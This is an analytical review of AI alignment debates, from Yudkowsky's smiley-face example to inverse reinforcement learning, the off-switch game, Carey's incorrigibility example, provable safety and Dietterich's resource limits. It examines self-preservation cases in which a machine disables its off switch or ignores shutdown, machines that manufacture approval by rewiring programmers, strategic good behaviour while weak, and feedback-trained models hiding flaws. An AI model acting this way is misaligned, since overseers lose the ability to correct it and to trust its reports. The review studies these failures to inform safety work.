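The smile example began as a criticism of a real proposal. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, suggested building simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Hibbard described the result as "unconditional love for all humans".

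Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list in May 2003 that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a machine just as well. *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes the objection, which includes a detail missing from the Edge essay. Yudkowsky thought the machine would appear to work as long as it either was unable to replace people with mannequins or calculated that it would lose a fight over doing so, which makes its good behaviour partly strategic.

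The example had changed from mannequins to smiley faces by June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In the chapter, published in 2008, he asks whether a neural network trained on smiling people would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a human smile. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason. He argued that the story needs a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face. In the exchange that followed, Hibbard pressed Yudkowsky to say whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness.

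Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories*, on the site Read the Sequences. He agreed that a program can easily tell a smiley face from a person by comparing pixels, but said that deciding whether a new thing counts as a smile is a different problem. Suppose the training set contains smiles, which the designers label positive, and frowns, cats, boats and cars, which they label negative. A concept that includes molecular smiley faces fits every label, and so does one that excludes them, so the labels don't determine which is right. Yudkowsky later added that the smile of someone with half their face burned off is also an obviously unusual case, but a machine can't infer from its being unusual whether it is positive or negative.

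He also calculated how many concepts are possible. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept of a smile classifies each image as a smile or not, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each labelled image rules out half of the remaining concepts, so a million labels reduce the exponent, 2^65,536, by only a million. A learner therefore depends almost entirely on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some concepts to others.

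This count applies equally to cats, which trained programs recognize well, so it shows that a learner needs a good bias but not that it will have a bad one. Yudkowsky's better argument is that some concepts depend on what people value. Hibbard finds it obvious that a molecular smiley face isn't a smile because he knows he doesn't want one. Yudkowsky compared this with the case of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was bitterly disputed. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder, because nobody there was on life support. A superintelligence with new technology would create many more cases that the old examples do not cover.

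Yudkowsky also told a story about an army neural network that seemed to have learned to spot camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He said that he had never found the original source and that the story might not be true.

His last point makes the dispute about recognition almost irrelevant. Even a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile could fix real faces in a permanent smile and start copying them. Hibbard could be right about smiley faces and the machine's goal would still be bad, because a smile is only a sign of what people want. In 2004, Hibbard revised his proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's idea of happiness. According to Soares, Hibbard acknowledged in 2012 that the original proposal was flawed.

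### Hume and the missing information

Yudkowsky argued that greater intelligence would not correct a bad goal. He drew on David Hume's 1739 observation that writers slip from describing how the world is to asserting how it ought to be. In Yudkowsky's modern version, an agent's utility function contains information that is not in its beliefs about the world. He compared an intergalactic civilization of strange, diverse and mostly happy minds with a universe in which most of the available matter has become paperclips. For any machine that prefers the civilization, he wrote, we can trace where that preference came from and imagine a slightly different machine that prefers the paperclips.

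The two machines can agree on every prediction, including how much people would hate (b), so no discovery about the world would show the second machine that it had made a mistake. Omohundro had written that goals are separable from reasoning, and Yudkowsky concluded that somebody has to supply the preference. Even designers who want a machine to do its own moral reasoning must first define the framework for it. Yudkowsky was not asking for obedience for its own sake, and he did not think machines should be slaves to people forever.

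Petersen turned Hume's point into a dilemma for anyone who wants a machine to learn its final goal. Learning requires a standard of correctness. If the machine changes its goal to meet some standard, then meeting that standard was its real final goal all along. If it changes its goal without a standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Yet people do seem to learn better final goals. When Scrooge comes to value cheer over money, we think his values have changed for the better.

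Petersen's solution relies on coherence, or how well an agent's goals and beliefs fit together. A machine whose goal both requires and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometres has to resolve the conflict, and it can do so without a further goal to guide it. He concluded that an ethical superintelligence is more likely than Bostrom allowed. But coherence may not be enough, and Petersen cited the philosopher Allan Gibbard's reply that a Caligula who wanted to maximize suffering could be thoroughly coherent. Petersen therefore also claimed that any superintelligence will hold certain beliefs which, combined with coherence, lead to ethical behaviour.

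Petersen's argument depends mostly on that claim. Yudkowsky's argument holds without it, because it requires only that an intelligent agent with terrible goals be possible. Petersen's more useful point is that working out what a vague goal means and choosing a new goal are hard to tell apart. For example, a machine that must decide whether staples are paperclips is doing some of both.

### Corporations as a precedent

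Hillis described a third way for goals to go wrong, which is that they drift after the system starts work. His examples were corporations and governments, whose goals are "never exactly aligned with the intentions of the designers". In his view, no intelligent chief executive believes that the company serves its shareholders efficiently, governments do not work relentlessly for their citizens, and democracies serve corporations better than they serve individuals. A later talk on Edge makes the same comparison and adds that the emergent goals of corporations and nation states can diverge from those of the people who own them and the people they influence.

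Corporations already exist, so we can see organizations chase a measure of success at the expense of their purpose without having to imagine nanotechnology. But corporations are made of people, who can refuse an order, leave or go to the newspapers, and a machine might have no such people inside it. Hillis also said that organizations continue to serve us, if imperfectly. Unlike Yudkowsky's examples, his comparison therefore gives some support to the hope that an imperfect goal can be good enough.

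Another contributor to the Edge collection argued that artificial minds will at first take their motives from the corporations, governments and other groups that build them. On that view, a machine could faithfully pursue its maker's goal, and that goal could still be wrong for everyone else.

### "It would know what we meant"

Many people object to these stories by saying that a superintelligence would surely understand what its makers wanted. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) develops this objection at length. The title comes from a magazine article by Gary Marcus, who imagined an all-powerful computer that is supposed to maximize human pleasure and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. In a similar story from MIRI, a superintelligence rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore remarked that most of us would question the sanity of a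 person who seriously proposed this, yet the machine in the story is supposed to be superintelligent.

Loosemore complained that the stories are inconsistent. His argument did not assume that the machine would share human morality. An intelligent machine would know that its concepts fit the world loosely, that its probabilities contain errors and that it has to cut its calculations short. When its programmers tell it that the dopamine plan comes from a design error, it has good evidence that something has gone wrong. The story works only if the machine replies, "I don't care." Loosemore called the assumption behind this reply the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He later claimed in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* that Omohundro had readily agreed in conversation that the doctrine was implicit in the kinds of AI under discussion.

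A machine can doubt its beliefs without doubting its goal. When programmers protest to the machine that maximizes detected smiles, it can accept that they meant happiness, that they made a mistake, and that they are horrified. This improves its model of the programmers but doesn't change the number of smiles that each action will produce, so the machine has no reason to choose differently.

Soares made the same point with contraception. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sexual pleasure to serve reproduction do not decide that contraceptives are abhorrent. The example shows that understanding a purpose does not produce a motive to fulfil it. It is a weak guide to how often AI training will fail, because developers, unlike natural selection, can watch a system and correct it as it learns, so animal breeding is probably a closer comparison.

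Loosemore had a better argument about what he called checking code, which compares the machine's plans with what the programmers said they wanted. Yudkowsky had called this "an extremely good idea" but warned that a machine that maximizes its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that is supposed to check with its programmers before acting would rewire them before asking. It might if approval simply adds to its score, because it could then gain by manufacturing approval. But if every action needs approval first, the rewiring does too. Yudkowsky's example therefore works only against the first design, though designers using the second must still define what counts as an action and as approval.

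Loosemore also thought the stories assumed one kind of machine, with a logical core that maximizes an explicit function. He preferred systems whose behavior comes from many weak constraints acting together, and noted that people were about seven billion working examples of these, while there were none of the logical kind. Today's language models are closer to the systems he preferred, since their knowledge is spread over billions of numbers rather than stored as readable statements. But he also predicted that a badly designed logical machine would notice its own contradiction and redesign itself to be safe. This prediction assumes the machine already wants to do what its makers intended.

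### What language models changed

For years, both sides had to argue about hypothetical machines. In 2023, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, could answer questions about what people meant. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that its abilities should make MIRI's researchers think alignment somewhat easier than they had supposed.

Barnett disputed the claim that it is hard to specify a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. He did not claim that MIRI had expected AI to be ignorant of human values. A machine that understood human values but lied about them or stayed silent would be useless for rating outcomes. GPT-4 gives its judgements when asked, and Barnett thought they approached those of an average human. He expected that developers would soon be able to use a later model as an adequate "human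 value function". He agreed that this would not make any machine care about maximizing the function.

Barnett cited examples from MIRI's researchers to show that MIRI had once thought the specification itself was hard. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse has a magic broom fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes, and explained that Mickey's objective had left out other things he cared about. In an older essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for his mother to be farther from the centre of a building, when he wants her rescued safe and sound. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron.

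Yudkowsky replied that MIRI had always been concerned with getting values into an AI's preferences rather than into its predictive model. He compared progress on the predictive model to having smooth ball bearings when trying to build a perpetual motion machine, since they help but were never the main difficulty. Soares said GPT-4 had not surprised him, because in about 2021 or 2022 he had predicted that language models would find ethical questions no harder than any others. He had long held that the larger task was to give a powerful mind any chosen goal at all.

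These replies partly miss Barnett's point, since he had already granted that caring is a separate problem. Some of the confusion also comes from the phrase "human values", which Barnett used to mean ordinary people's judgements. Yudkowsky has sometimes used it to mean what people would want if they knew and understood far more, and GPT-4 is poor evidence about that. But Barnett could point out that Yudkowsky's minimum standard for success is much lower. In a later essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he was not asking for perfect goals, only for an AI that does not almost certainly kill everyone.

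Barnett was right at least about timing. He guessed that MIRI had expected machines to understand language only just before AGI, too late to use that ability to make them safe. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised the remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Rob Bensinger of MIRI acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such good language abilities so early. Developers now have a system that can judge human preferences fairly well without being a superintelligence, which the 2015 essay gave no reason to expect.

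The smile example therefore needs revising. If designers replaced the smile detector with GPT-4's judgement, the tiny faces would presumably score close to zero. The machine would then search for outcomes that GPT-4 rates too highly, and a strong machine would search much further than any tester. A judge as good as an average human might not be good enough, since average humans can be fooled.

A year later, Barnett restated his case in terms of behaviour. He recalled that around 2015 many people who wrote about AI safety expected designers to give a general AI a specific goal, which it would pursue to a disastrous extreme. But language models usually do what the user meant. This is a problem for the older view, because it concerns the models' behaviour as well as their knowledge. Yudkowsky can answer that his smile machine also behaves well while it is weak. That answer is consistent, but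 it means that good behaviour by today's models can hardly count against his theory, so the theory is difficult to test before it is too late.

Yudkowsky and Soares gave their current version of the argument in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?* allows that human concepts might become tangled up with an AI's drives, and that drives vaguely related to those concepts might even survive into superintelligence. It holds that this would probably not save us, because "caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target". On this account, a machine may know the difference between smiles and happiness and still have drives that only loosely match either, whereas Yudkowsky's 2015 machine went wrong because its examples did not separate the two.

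Much depends on how exactly a machine's goals must match the intended ones. Hillis's corporations often miss their target and still feed billions of people. In the smile example, however, a small gap between two goals leads to catastrophe once the machine is powerful enough. Russell wrote in 2015 that researchers did not yet understand to what extent better decision-making might increase the danger from small errors in a machine's values.

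## Proposed remedies: learning human values and limiting machines from outside

Russell's answer to a badly chosen utility function was to have the machine learn what people value by watching them. Omohundro also wanted machines to have human values, but he sought limits that would hold even if a machine's values were bad, and Dietterich relied on limits alone. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, had sorted proposals in a similar way, into constraints from outside the machine, safe designs for the machine itself and measures for society as a whole. Bostrom's book similarly distinguishes limiting what a machine can do from shaping what it wants. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought confinement was promising in the medium term and value learning was among the most promising approaches in the long term, so Russell's idea was already respectable when Edge asked its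 question.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward. Andrew Ng and Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assuming that the observed behaviour was optimal. Let π\* be the person's observed policy, or rule for choosing actions, and let V(π, R, *s*) be the total reward that a policy π can expect from state *s* onwards under a reward function R. The task is to find an R for which

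V(π\*, R, *s*) ≥ V(π, R, *s*) for every state *s* and every policy π.

In other words, what the person did must score at least as well as anything else they could have done. In Russell's example on Edge, a domestic robot watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns something about how desirable coffee is in some circumstances. A robot with an English owner learns how desirable tea is in all circumstances. The robot learns its part in the joint task of bringing about what its owner values, without coming to want coffee or tea for itself.

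The inequality has too many solutions. If R is zero everywhere, both sides are zero and every policy is optimal, so this reward function always solves the problem, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. IISc's *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual fix, which is to add a second objective. One popular choice is to find the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

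Suppose the owner always picks coffee over tea, and rewards must lie between 0 and 1. The reward pairs (1, 0), (0.6, 0.5) and (0, 0) for coffee and tea are all consistent with these choices. Choosing the pair with the widest margin gives (1, 0), but the owner may like tea almost as much as coffee. If the coffee runs out, a robot that has learned (1, 0) might go to great trouble to find more when tea would have been good enough.

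### The trouble with irrational people

Russell did not think the problem would be easy in practice, because people are "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed". Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, worked out how much this hinders learning a person's values. They described a person by a reward function R and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(R), and has to infer both *p* and R from it.

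A man who has told everyone that he is giving up smoking buys a packet of cigarettes. He may value smoking above his health and be acting sensibly, or he may value his health and have a weak will. More strangely, he may value nothing and act from pure habit, or he may want the opposite of everything he seems to want and always act against those wants. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this last kind of explanation is always possible, because if a planner and a reward produce some behaviour, reversing both produces the same behaviour, much as two minus signs cancel.

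More observation does not help a machine work out a person's reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the machine already knew exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even then, any reward function could fit that behaviour if nothing was assumed about how the person turned rewards into actions. They used an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine then does, its mistake is at least half as large as the worst possible one under at least one of the reward functions that fit.

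Scientists often escape this kind of difficulty by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and found that this preference favours the wrong answers. "He does whatever he does, and values nothing" adds very little to the length of a description of the man's behaviour. A believable account has to specify which of his acts are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For example, psychologists have found that thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes how much people will pay for goods, and that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of somebody's values would have to quantify such effects. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the empty explanations are among the simplest, but only argued that the believable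 ones are complicated.

They concluded that a machine needs some "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value and what counts as a mistake, and that it can't learn these by watching people. They recognised this as a case of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", on which Yudkowsky had based his own essay. They still saw hope, because people judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Designers would have to find out what they are and build them into the machine.

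### Russell's reasons for optimism

Russell gave five reasons to think that machines could learn human values anyway. The first was the mass of data on what people do and, "crucially", on their attitudes to what they do. He compared this with customary international law, which relies on what states do when they act from a sense of obligation. Attitudes are more useful than behaviour alone. If the smoker says that he regrets buying the packet, that is some evidence that the purchase was the mistake. Such data narrow the possibilities, but a machine still has to assume that his regret is a better guide than his purchase, and Armstrong and Mindermann cited research in which people described their own values differently when the questions came in a different order. GPT-4's later success at rating outcomes after training on human writing suggests that Russell was right about how much information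 the data contain.

Russell also argued that learning human values does not seem intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is the strongest objection to this. A failed prediction can expose a machine's bad theory of eclipses, but a machine that has the smoker's values backwards may predict every purchase he makes, so its errors may never show. This is a difference in principle, though it leaves open how much work it would take to supply the missing assumptions. Omohundro was almost as hopeful as Russell. On his blog, Self-Aware Systems, he wrote that he had seen no evidence that aligning a machine's goals was extremely hard, but he warned that simple proposals tend to bring back the same bad behaviour in a more complicated form.

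Russell added that machines can share what they learn about human values to the extent that people share those values. This would save much repeated work. But Russell admitted that values have "regional variations", and people's standards for judging behaviour also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cited a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same acts in systematically different ways. Sharing would also copy any mistaken assumption into every machine that relied on the shared knowledge.

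Russell thought that firms would have solid economic incentives to solve the problem as machines moved into homes and onto roads. Nobody will buy a second household robot from a company whose first one misunderstood what the family wanted. This incentive is weaker for rare or distant harms, and competition can work against it. In *A Roadmap for the Value-Loading Problem*, Hoang (2018) warned that designers in a race between companies or countries may discard safety measures they find too costly. He concluded that researchers should offer methods that are cheap and easy to adopt, which further constrains a problem he already considered extremely challenging.

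Russell's remaining reason was a proposal for how to build the machine. Its designers would give it very broad initial beliefs about what people might value and make it averse to risk. Before doing anything serious, it would hold a long conversation with people and explore their literature and history to find out "what we really, really want". This idea remained influential the longest of the five.

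### The off-switch game

A year later, Russell and three colleagues turned the idea into a small mathematical model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot is considering an action without knowing its value to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims to get the best result for the person, whatever that turns out to be.

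Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3, and being off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. If the robot waits, an informed person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The robot does better by leaving the decision to the person, so it has no reason to disable its off switch.

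In the earlier example, the machine with a task to finish did better by disabling its switch because being shut down gave it no information about whether the task was worth doing. The same would happen here if the person pressed the switch at random. With a 10 per cent chance of a random press, waiting would be worth only 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the robot would do better to act at once. The robot gains from waiting only because the person tends to press the switch when the action is bad.

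Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined the incentive to wait, Δ, as the gain over the robot's next best choice. If *U* is the value of the action and the person always decides correctly,

Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0) }.

In the example, Δ is 0.3, which is the smaller of 0.7 and 0.3 and also the difference between 0.7 and 0.4. Δ is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

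### How deference fades

The incentive shrinks as the robot becomes surer of itself. When people sometimes make mistakes, it can disappear altogether:

| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for someone who is always right | Wait for someone who is wrong 5 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

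In the bottom row, the robot gains 0.01 by waiting for a perfect judge and loses 0.04 by waiting for a good but fallible one. If the action is more likely good than bad, waiting helps in this example only when the person's chance of being wrong is lower than the chance that the action is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought it was sometimes acceptable for a robot not to wait. For example, they thought that if a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool, offering the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible. But a very capable machine might treat every adult like the toddler. Hoang raised this objection, writing that a superintelligence will probably believe it can do a better job than the people who might interrupt it.

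Designers could try to keep the robot uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that it was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. With more uncertainty than that, the robot had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value, and the loss grew when it had more actions to choose from. They also noted that the person is the robot's only source of information in their model, and that a robot with other ways to learn might have less reason to keep its off switch.

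The model further assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, with Russell again among them, dropped this assumption. In their main example, an assistant has some code to delete files on a user's computer. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely:

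| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user's best rule is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, and the average result is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Even though the user is perfectly rational and the assistant shares the user's interests exactly, the best plan for both is for the assistant to sometimes act without asking. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the user more information, an obvious remedy, sometimes makes the assistant defer less.

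Carey (2017) makes a deeper criticism in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader theory behind the off-switch game.) In Carey's example, the robot's picture of what people might value contains a programming error. The robot has the right reward function in 90 per cent of cases and one with a wrong sign in the other 10 per cent. In half of the faulty cases, or 5 per cent of the total, it ignores an instruction to shut down and causes a loss of 50, which is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. Since nobody can gain more than 2 from the game, no strategy makes the robot worth having. If its designers hard-code it to obey the instruction, the same robot is worth 0.9 on average.

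The faulty machine is uncertain, as Russell wanted, but the possibilities it considers are wrong, so it has no reason to follow the person's correction. Carey observed that a shutdown button is meant for when every other safeguard has failed, so an incentive to obey it is of little use if it depends on those safeguards. He preferred systems whose obedience depends on one small, verified piece of code. His variations on the game show that hard-coding obedience isn't a full solution either, since it works only if the machine can't avoid receiving the instruction.

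A later result suggests that part of the difficulty comes from combining all of an agent's goals into one number. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can make a maximizing agent meet all of five standard criteria for accepting correction in every world of a certain class. These worlds include an off switch and a way for the agent to tamper with its own rewards. The paper proposes keeping several reward functions in strict order, so that the task counts only after the safety requirements have been met in full. Under this plan, no amount of success at the task can make up for resisting shutdown, whereas a big enough task could always outweigh the penalty in the earlier off-switch example.

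### Learned preferences in 2025 and 2026

Developers adopted the first half of Russell's proposal much more readily than the second. The usual way to make a language model helpful is to show it good answers and then train it on a reward learned from people's comparisons between answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews this field as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, because the machine infers what people want from their behavior, which here is mostly choosing the better of two answers.

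In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) came nearer to the original idea by learning a reward from examples alone. They trained a simple classifier to tell good example answers from a small language model's own answers, using eight measurements, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length. They then rewarded the model for answers that resembled the examples. With 4,000 examples, a model that had only copied them beat the original model in 79 per cent of decided comparisons, and further training on the learned reward raised this to 86 per cent. Training the copying model to maximize the helpfulness and harmlessness scores instead lowered it to 74 per cent. This slightly supports Russell's idea, because a reward learned from examples did better than one the researchers had put together by hand.

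However, the experiment shows less than the paper's title suggests. GPT-5.1 wrote the examples and another language model judged the results, so the learned reward describes one model's habits as approved by another. The experiment is still relevant to Russell's "regional variations" because Wiliński and colleagues learned separate rewards for adults and children, then trained one model to serve both. Its answers improved for each group.

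These methods mostly leave out the uncertainty about human goals on which the off-switch game depends, because training produces a reward and the model learns to score well on it. Garber and colleagues also cite work showing that when people giving feedback see only part of what a model does, RLHF can lead it to present work that looks good but has hidden flaws. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes assistance games, the family to which the off-switch game belongs, as an alternative that removes this incentive to deceive, because the assistant's success depends on what the user really wants rather than on the feedback. Assistance games have been hard to use because reasoning with uncertainty over many possible goals takes a great deal of computation, and because the assistant needs a good model of how people respond to it. The paper tests solutions in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant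 helps someone build a structure without being told what it is. This is progress on a problem that researchers had long considered intractable, but the goal is much easier to infer from a half-built house than it is in most human affairs.

### Getting it right the first time

Yudkowsky would not have expected any of this to be enough. He wrote that nobody had a full solution even in principle, though he did not mean that one was impossible. He feared that people "may have to get it right the first time", and he thought that having to get anything in AI right on the first try should make anyone who knew the field scream in terror.

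Ordinary engineering is safe largely because engineers survive their failures, learn from them and try again. Suppose each attempt at a new design has an independent 10 per cent chance of working. Engineers who can try 20 times have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success, but if the first failure ends the series, their chance is only 10 per cent.

People can also learn from the failures of weaker machines, provided that stronger ones go wrong in the same ways. Yudkowsky's smiley-face example describes a case in which they don't, but he claimed only that this may happen and gave no argument that it is typical. People will have many attempts at making machines safe if the machines improve by small steps and show their faults early, but only one if a single step takes a machine from harmless to uncontrollable.

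Russell's design is partly meant to give designers more than one attempt, because a machine that treats correction as useful information can have bad values for a while without disaster. Carey's game shows a weakness in this design. The machine accepts correction only if its uncertainty covers the error it actually has, so designers must get that uncertainty right the first time, even if they needn't get the values right. That still requires less than a complete theory of what is good. Hoang likewise wanted a pragmatic partial solution as soon as possible, with values that were good enough rather than perfect.

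Yudkowsky complained that the algorithms of the day were too weak to test a solution on. That complaint is now dated, because language models can display at least a few of the difficulties he foresaw, including work that only looks good, and researchers can test remedies on these models. The tests don't settle whether a remedy that works on a machine people can correct will still work on one they can't.

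### Omohundro's keys and proofs

If nobody can be sure of a machine's values, it makes sense to want barriers that work regardless of them. Hoang thought that AI safety should avoid relying on people, who can be tired, drunk or blackmailed, and noted that cryptographers already work on this principle. Omohundro used cryptography as his main example to show that no machine could become impossible to control. He wrote that even the whole universe, working as a giant quantum computer, could not have discovered a "500 bit hard cryptographic key" since the big bang. He credited this to the physicist Seth Lloyd, who had estimated that the universe could have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations in that time.

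The relevant numbers are these:

| Quantity | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Possible 500-bit keys, 2^500 | 3 × 10^150 |
| Steps to find one by Grover's quantum search, about 2^250 | 2 × 10^75 |
| Lloyd's limit on the universe's operations | 10^120 |

On a simple count of operations, Omohundro's claim is wrong. A computer that tries the keys one at a time would need far more operations than the universe has had, but Omohundro specified a quantum computer, which can use Grover's search to find one item among N in roughly √N steps. That takes about 2^250 steps, and Lloyd's limit is more than 10^44 times larger. Even if each step needed a trillion operations, the total would be far below the limit.

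He has two possible defences. Grover's search doesn't divide well among many computers, since a million of them finish only a thousand times sooner than one, and a universe full of separate computers would do much worse than the count suggests. He may also have used "500 bit hard" to mean a key that takes 2^500 steps to find by the best available method, quantum or not. Either way, a longer key would fix the problem. Grover's search would need about 2^400 steps, or 2.6 × 10^120, to find an 800-bit key, which is just over Lloyd's limit.

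Mathematics can still set limits that no amount of intelligence overcomes, even though the example was a bad one. It is less clear how much of the control problem such limits cover. A cryptographic key protects only what it locks, and Omohundro knew that the systems around the keys were poor. He listed post-quantum cryptography (codes designed to withstand quantum computers), indistinguishability obfuscation (a way of scrambling a program so that it still runs but hides how it works) and smart contracts (agreements that software on a blockchain carries out automatically). He called these promising components and asked for a whole software infrastructure that is "mathematically provably correct and secure".

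A proof of this kind is stronger than any test because it covers every input, whereas testers can try a program on a million inputs and miss the one that fails. Omohundro returned to the idea with Tegmark in a 2023 paper, *Provably Safe Systems*, which argues that people should build AGIs that provably meet requirements set by people, and that this is the only path to guaranteed control. The plan depends on the fact that a proof can be easy to check even when it is extremely hard to find. People could therefore let a powerful AI look for the proof and use a short, simple program to verify it, without having to trust the AI.

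One objection to such proofs is that someone has to write the requirement in mathematical form. That is possible for "this program never writes to that part of the memory", but "this machine never harms anybody" raises all the difficulties of stating human values. Another is that a proof applies only to a description of the world, so a perfectly verified controller for a water pump can still cause a flood if its sensor is broken. Proofs therefore look most useful for narrow and critical parts, such as the small verified module that Carey wanted for obeying a shutdown instruction. Such a module would be worth having, but it would fall well short of guaranteeing that an AGI is safe.

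In his Edge essay, Omohundro did not expect locks and proofs to be enough. He noted that only one of at least 27 human species survives. He thought it survived because its members learned to limit their individual drives and cooperate, restrained by moral emotions from the inside and by laws and economic institutions from the outside. He wanted both kinds of restraint for machines. The analogy is appealing, but laws work on people partly because no person is much stronger than everyone else combined.

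### Dietterich's four steps

Dietterich proposed a more ordinary barrier. He argued that an intelligence explosion cannot happen by accident, because it needs a system that repeats four steps:

1. It carries out experiments on the world, since reasoning alone seldom extends knowledge outside fields such as mathematics.
2. It discovers simplifying structures that make hard problems manageable.
3. It designs and builds new computing devices and algorithms that use these discoveries.
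4. It gives the new devices autonomy and resources, so that they can go through the same steps and produce still more powerful "offspring".

Dietterich's most interesting point is that an intelligence explosion would require new discoveries. As far as anyone knows, the computation needed to find exact solutions to most interesting problems grows exponentially with their size. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. Faster machines alone therefore don't lead to an explosion, and each generation has to find new shortcuts. Dietterich did not rely on these shortcuts running out, because few computer scientists would say that their research has reached its limits.

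He thought the first three steps were harmless in themselves and potentially very beneficial. He considered regulating how machines design new algorithms and devices, as others had suggested for synthetic biology, but expected such rules to be difficult to enforce. He therefore proposed limiting resources at the fourth step, which no system he knew of had taken as of 2015.

Dietterich's confidence that such limits are easy is the weakest part of his essay. An engineer testing a new device wants it to stay within its limits, and the test soon ends. But the owner of a system that designs better systems has every reason to give it more computing power, because that makes it more valuable. Hoang's worry about competition also applies, since even if a limit is technically simple, somebody has to keep choosing it while rivals may not. Dietterich's most demanding requirement comes near the end,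 where he insists that people must understand the new knowledge and capabilities before they devote large resources to using them.

Machines have meanwhile taken on more of the design work. Hoang cited a 2017 system that designed AI models better than people had, and concluded that self-improving AI in some sense already existed. The 2026 experiment by Wiliński and colleagues, though not about automated research, suggests how ordinary such help has become. To improve one language model, the researchers used another to write training examples, another to score answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and another to judge the outcome. The researchers still chose the question, the measurements and the amount of training, so in Dietterich's terms machines did part of the third step and none of the fourth.

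A single experiment can't show how far this has gone elsewhere, but it does affect Dietterich's proposal. If AI models routinely help to build other AI models, a rule against machines designing algorithms would forbid much of normal AI development, so he was probably right not to propose one. The share of research done by machines is also a poor measure of how close an intelligence explosion is. A laboratory could automate nearly all its experiments and stay within Dietterich's limit, provided that people decided how much computing power each new system received and understood the system well enough to decide sensibly. The second condition becomes harder to meet as machines do more of the work, because the people allotting the computing power will have designed less of what they are approving.

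## The physicists' argument from odds and stakes

Even if a capable machine could go wrong as Russell and Yudkowsky described, people still have to decide how likely that must be before they act. Aguirre (2015), in *The Odds On AI*, gave the most direct answer in the Edge collection. He thought AGI was unlikely to arrive soon, expected it to turn out badly if it did, and argued that even a small chance of losing everything is too large to ignore.

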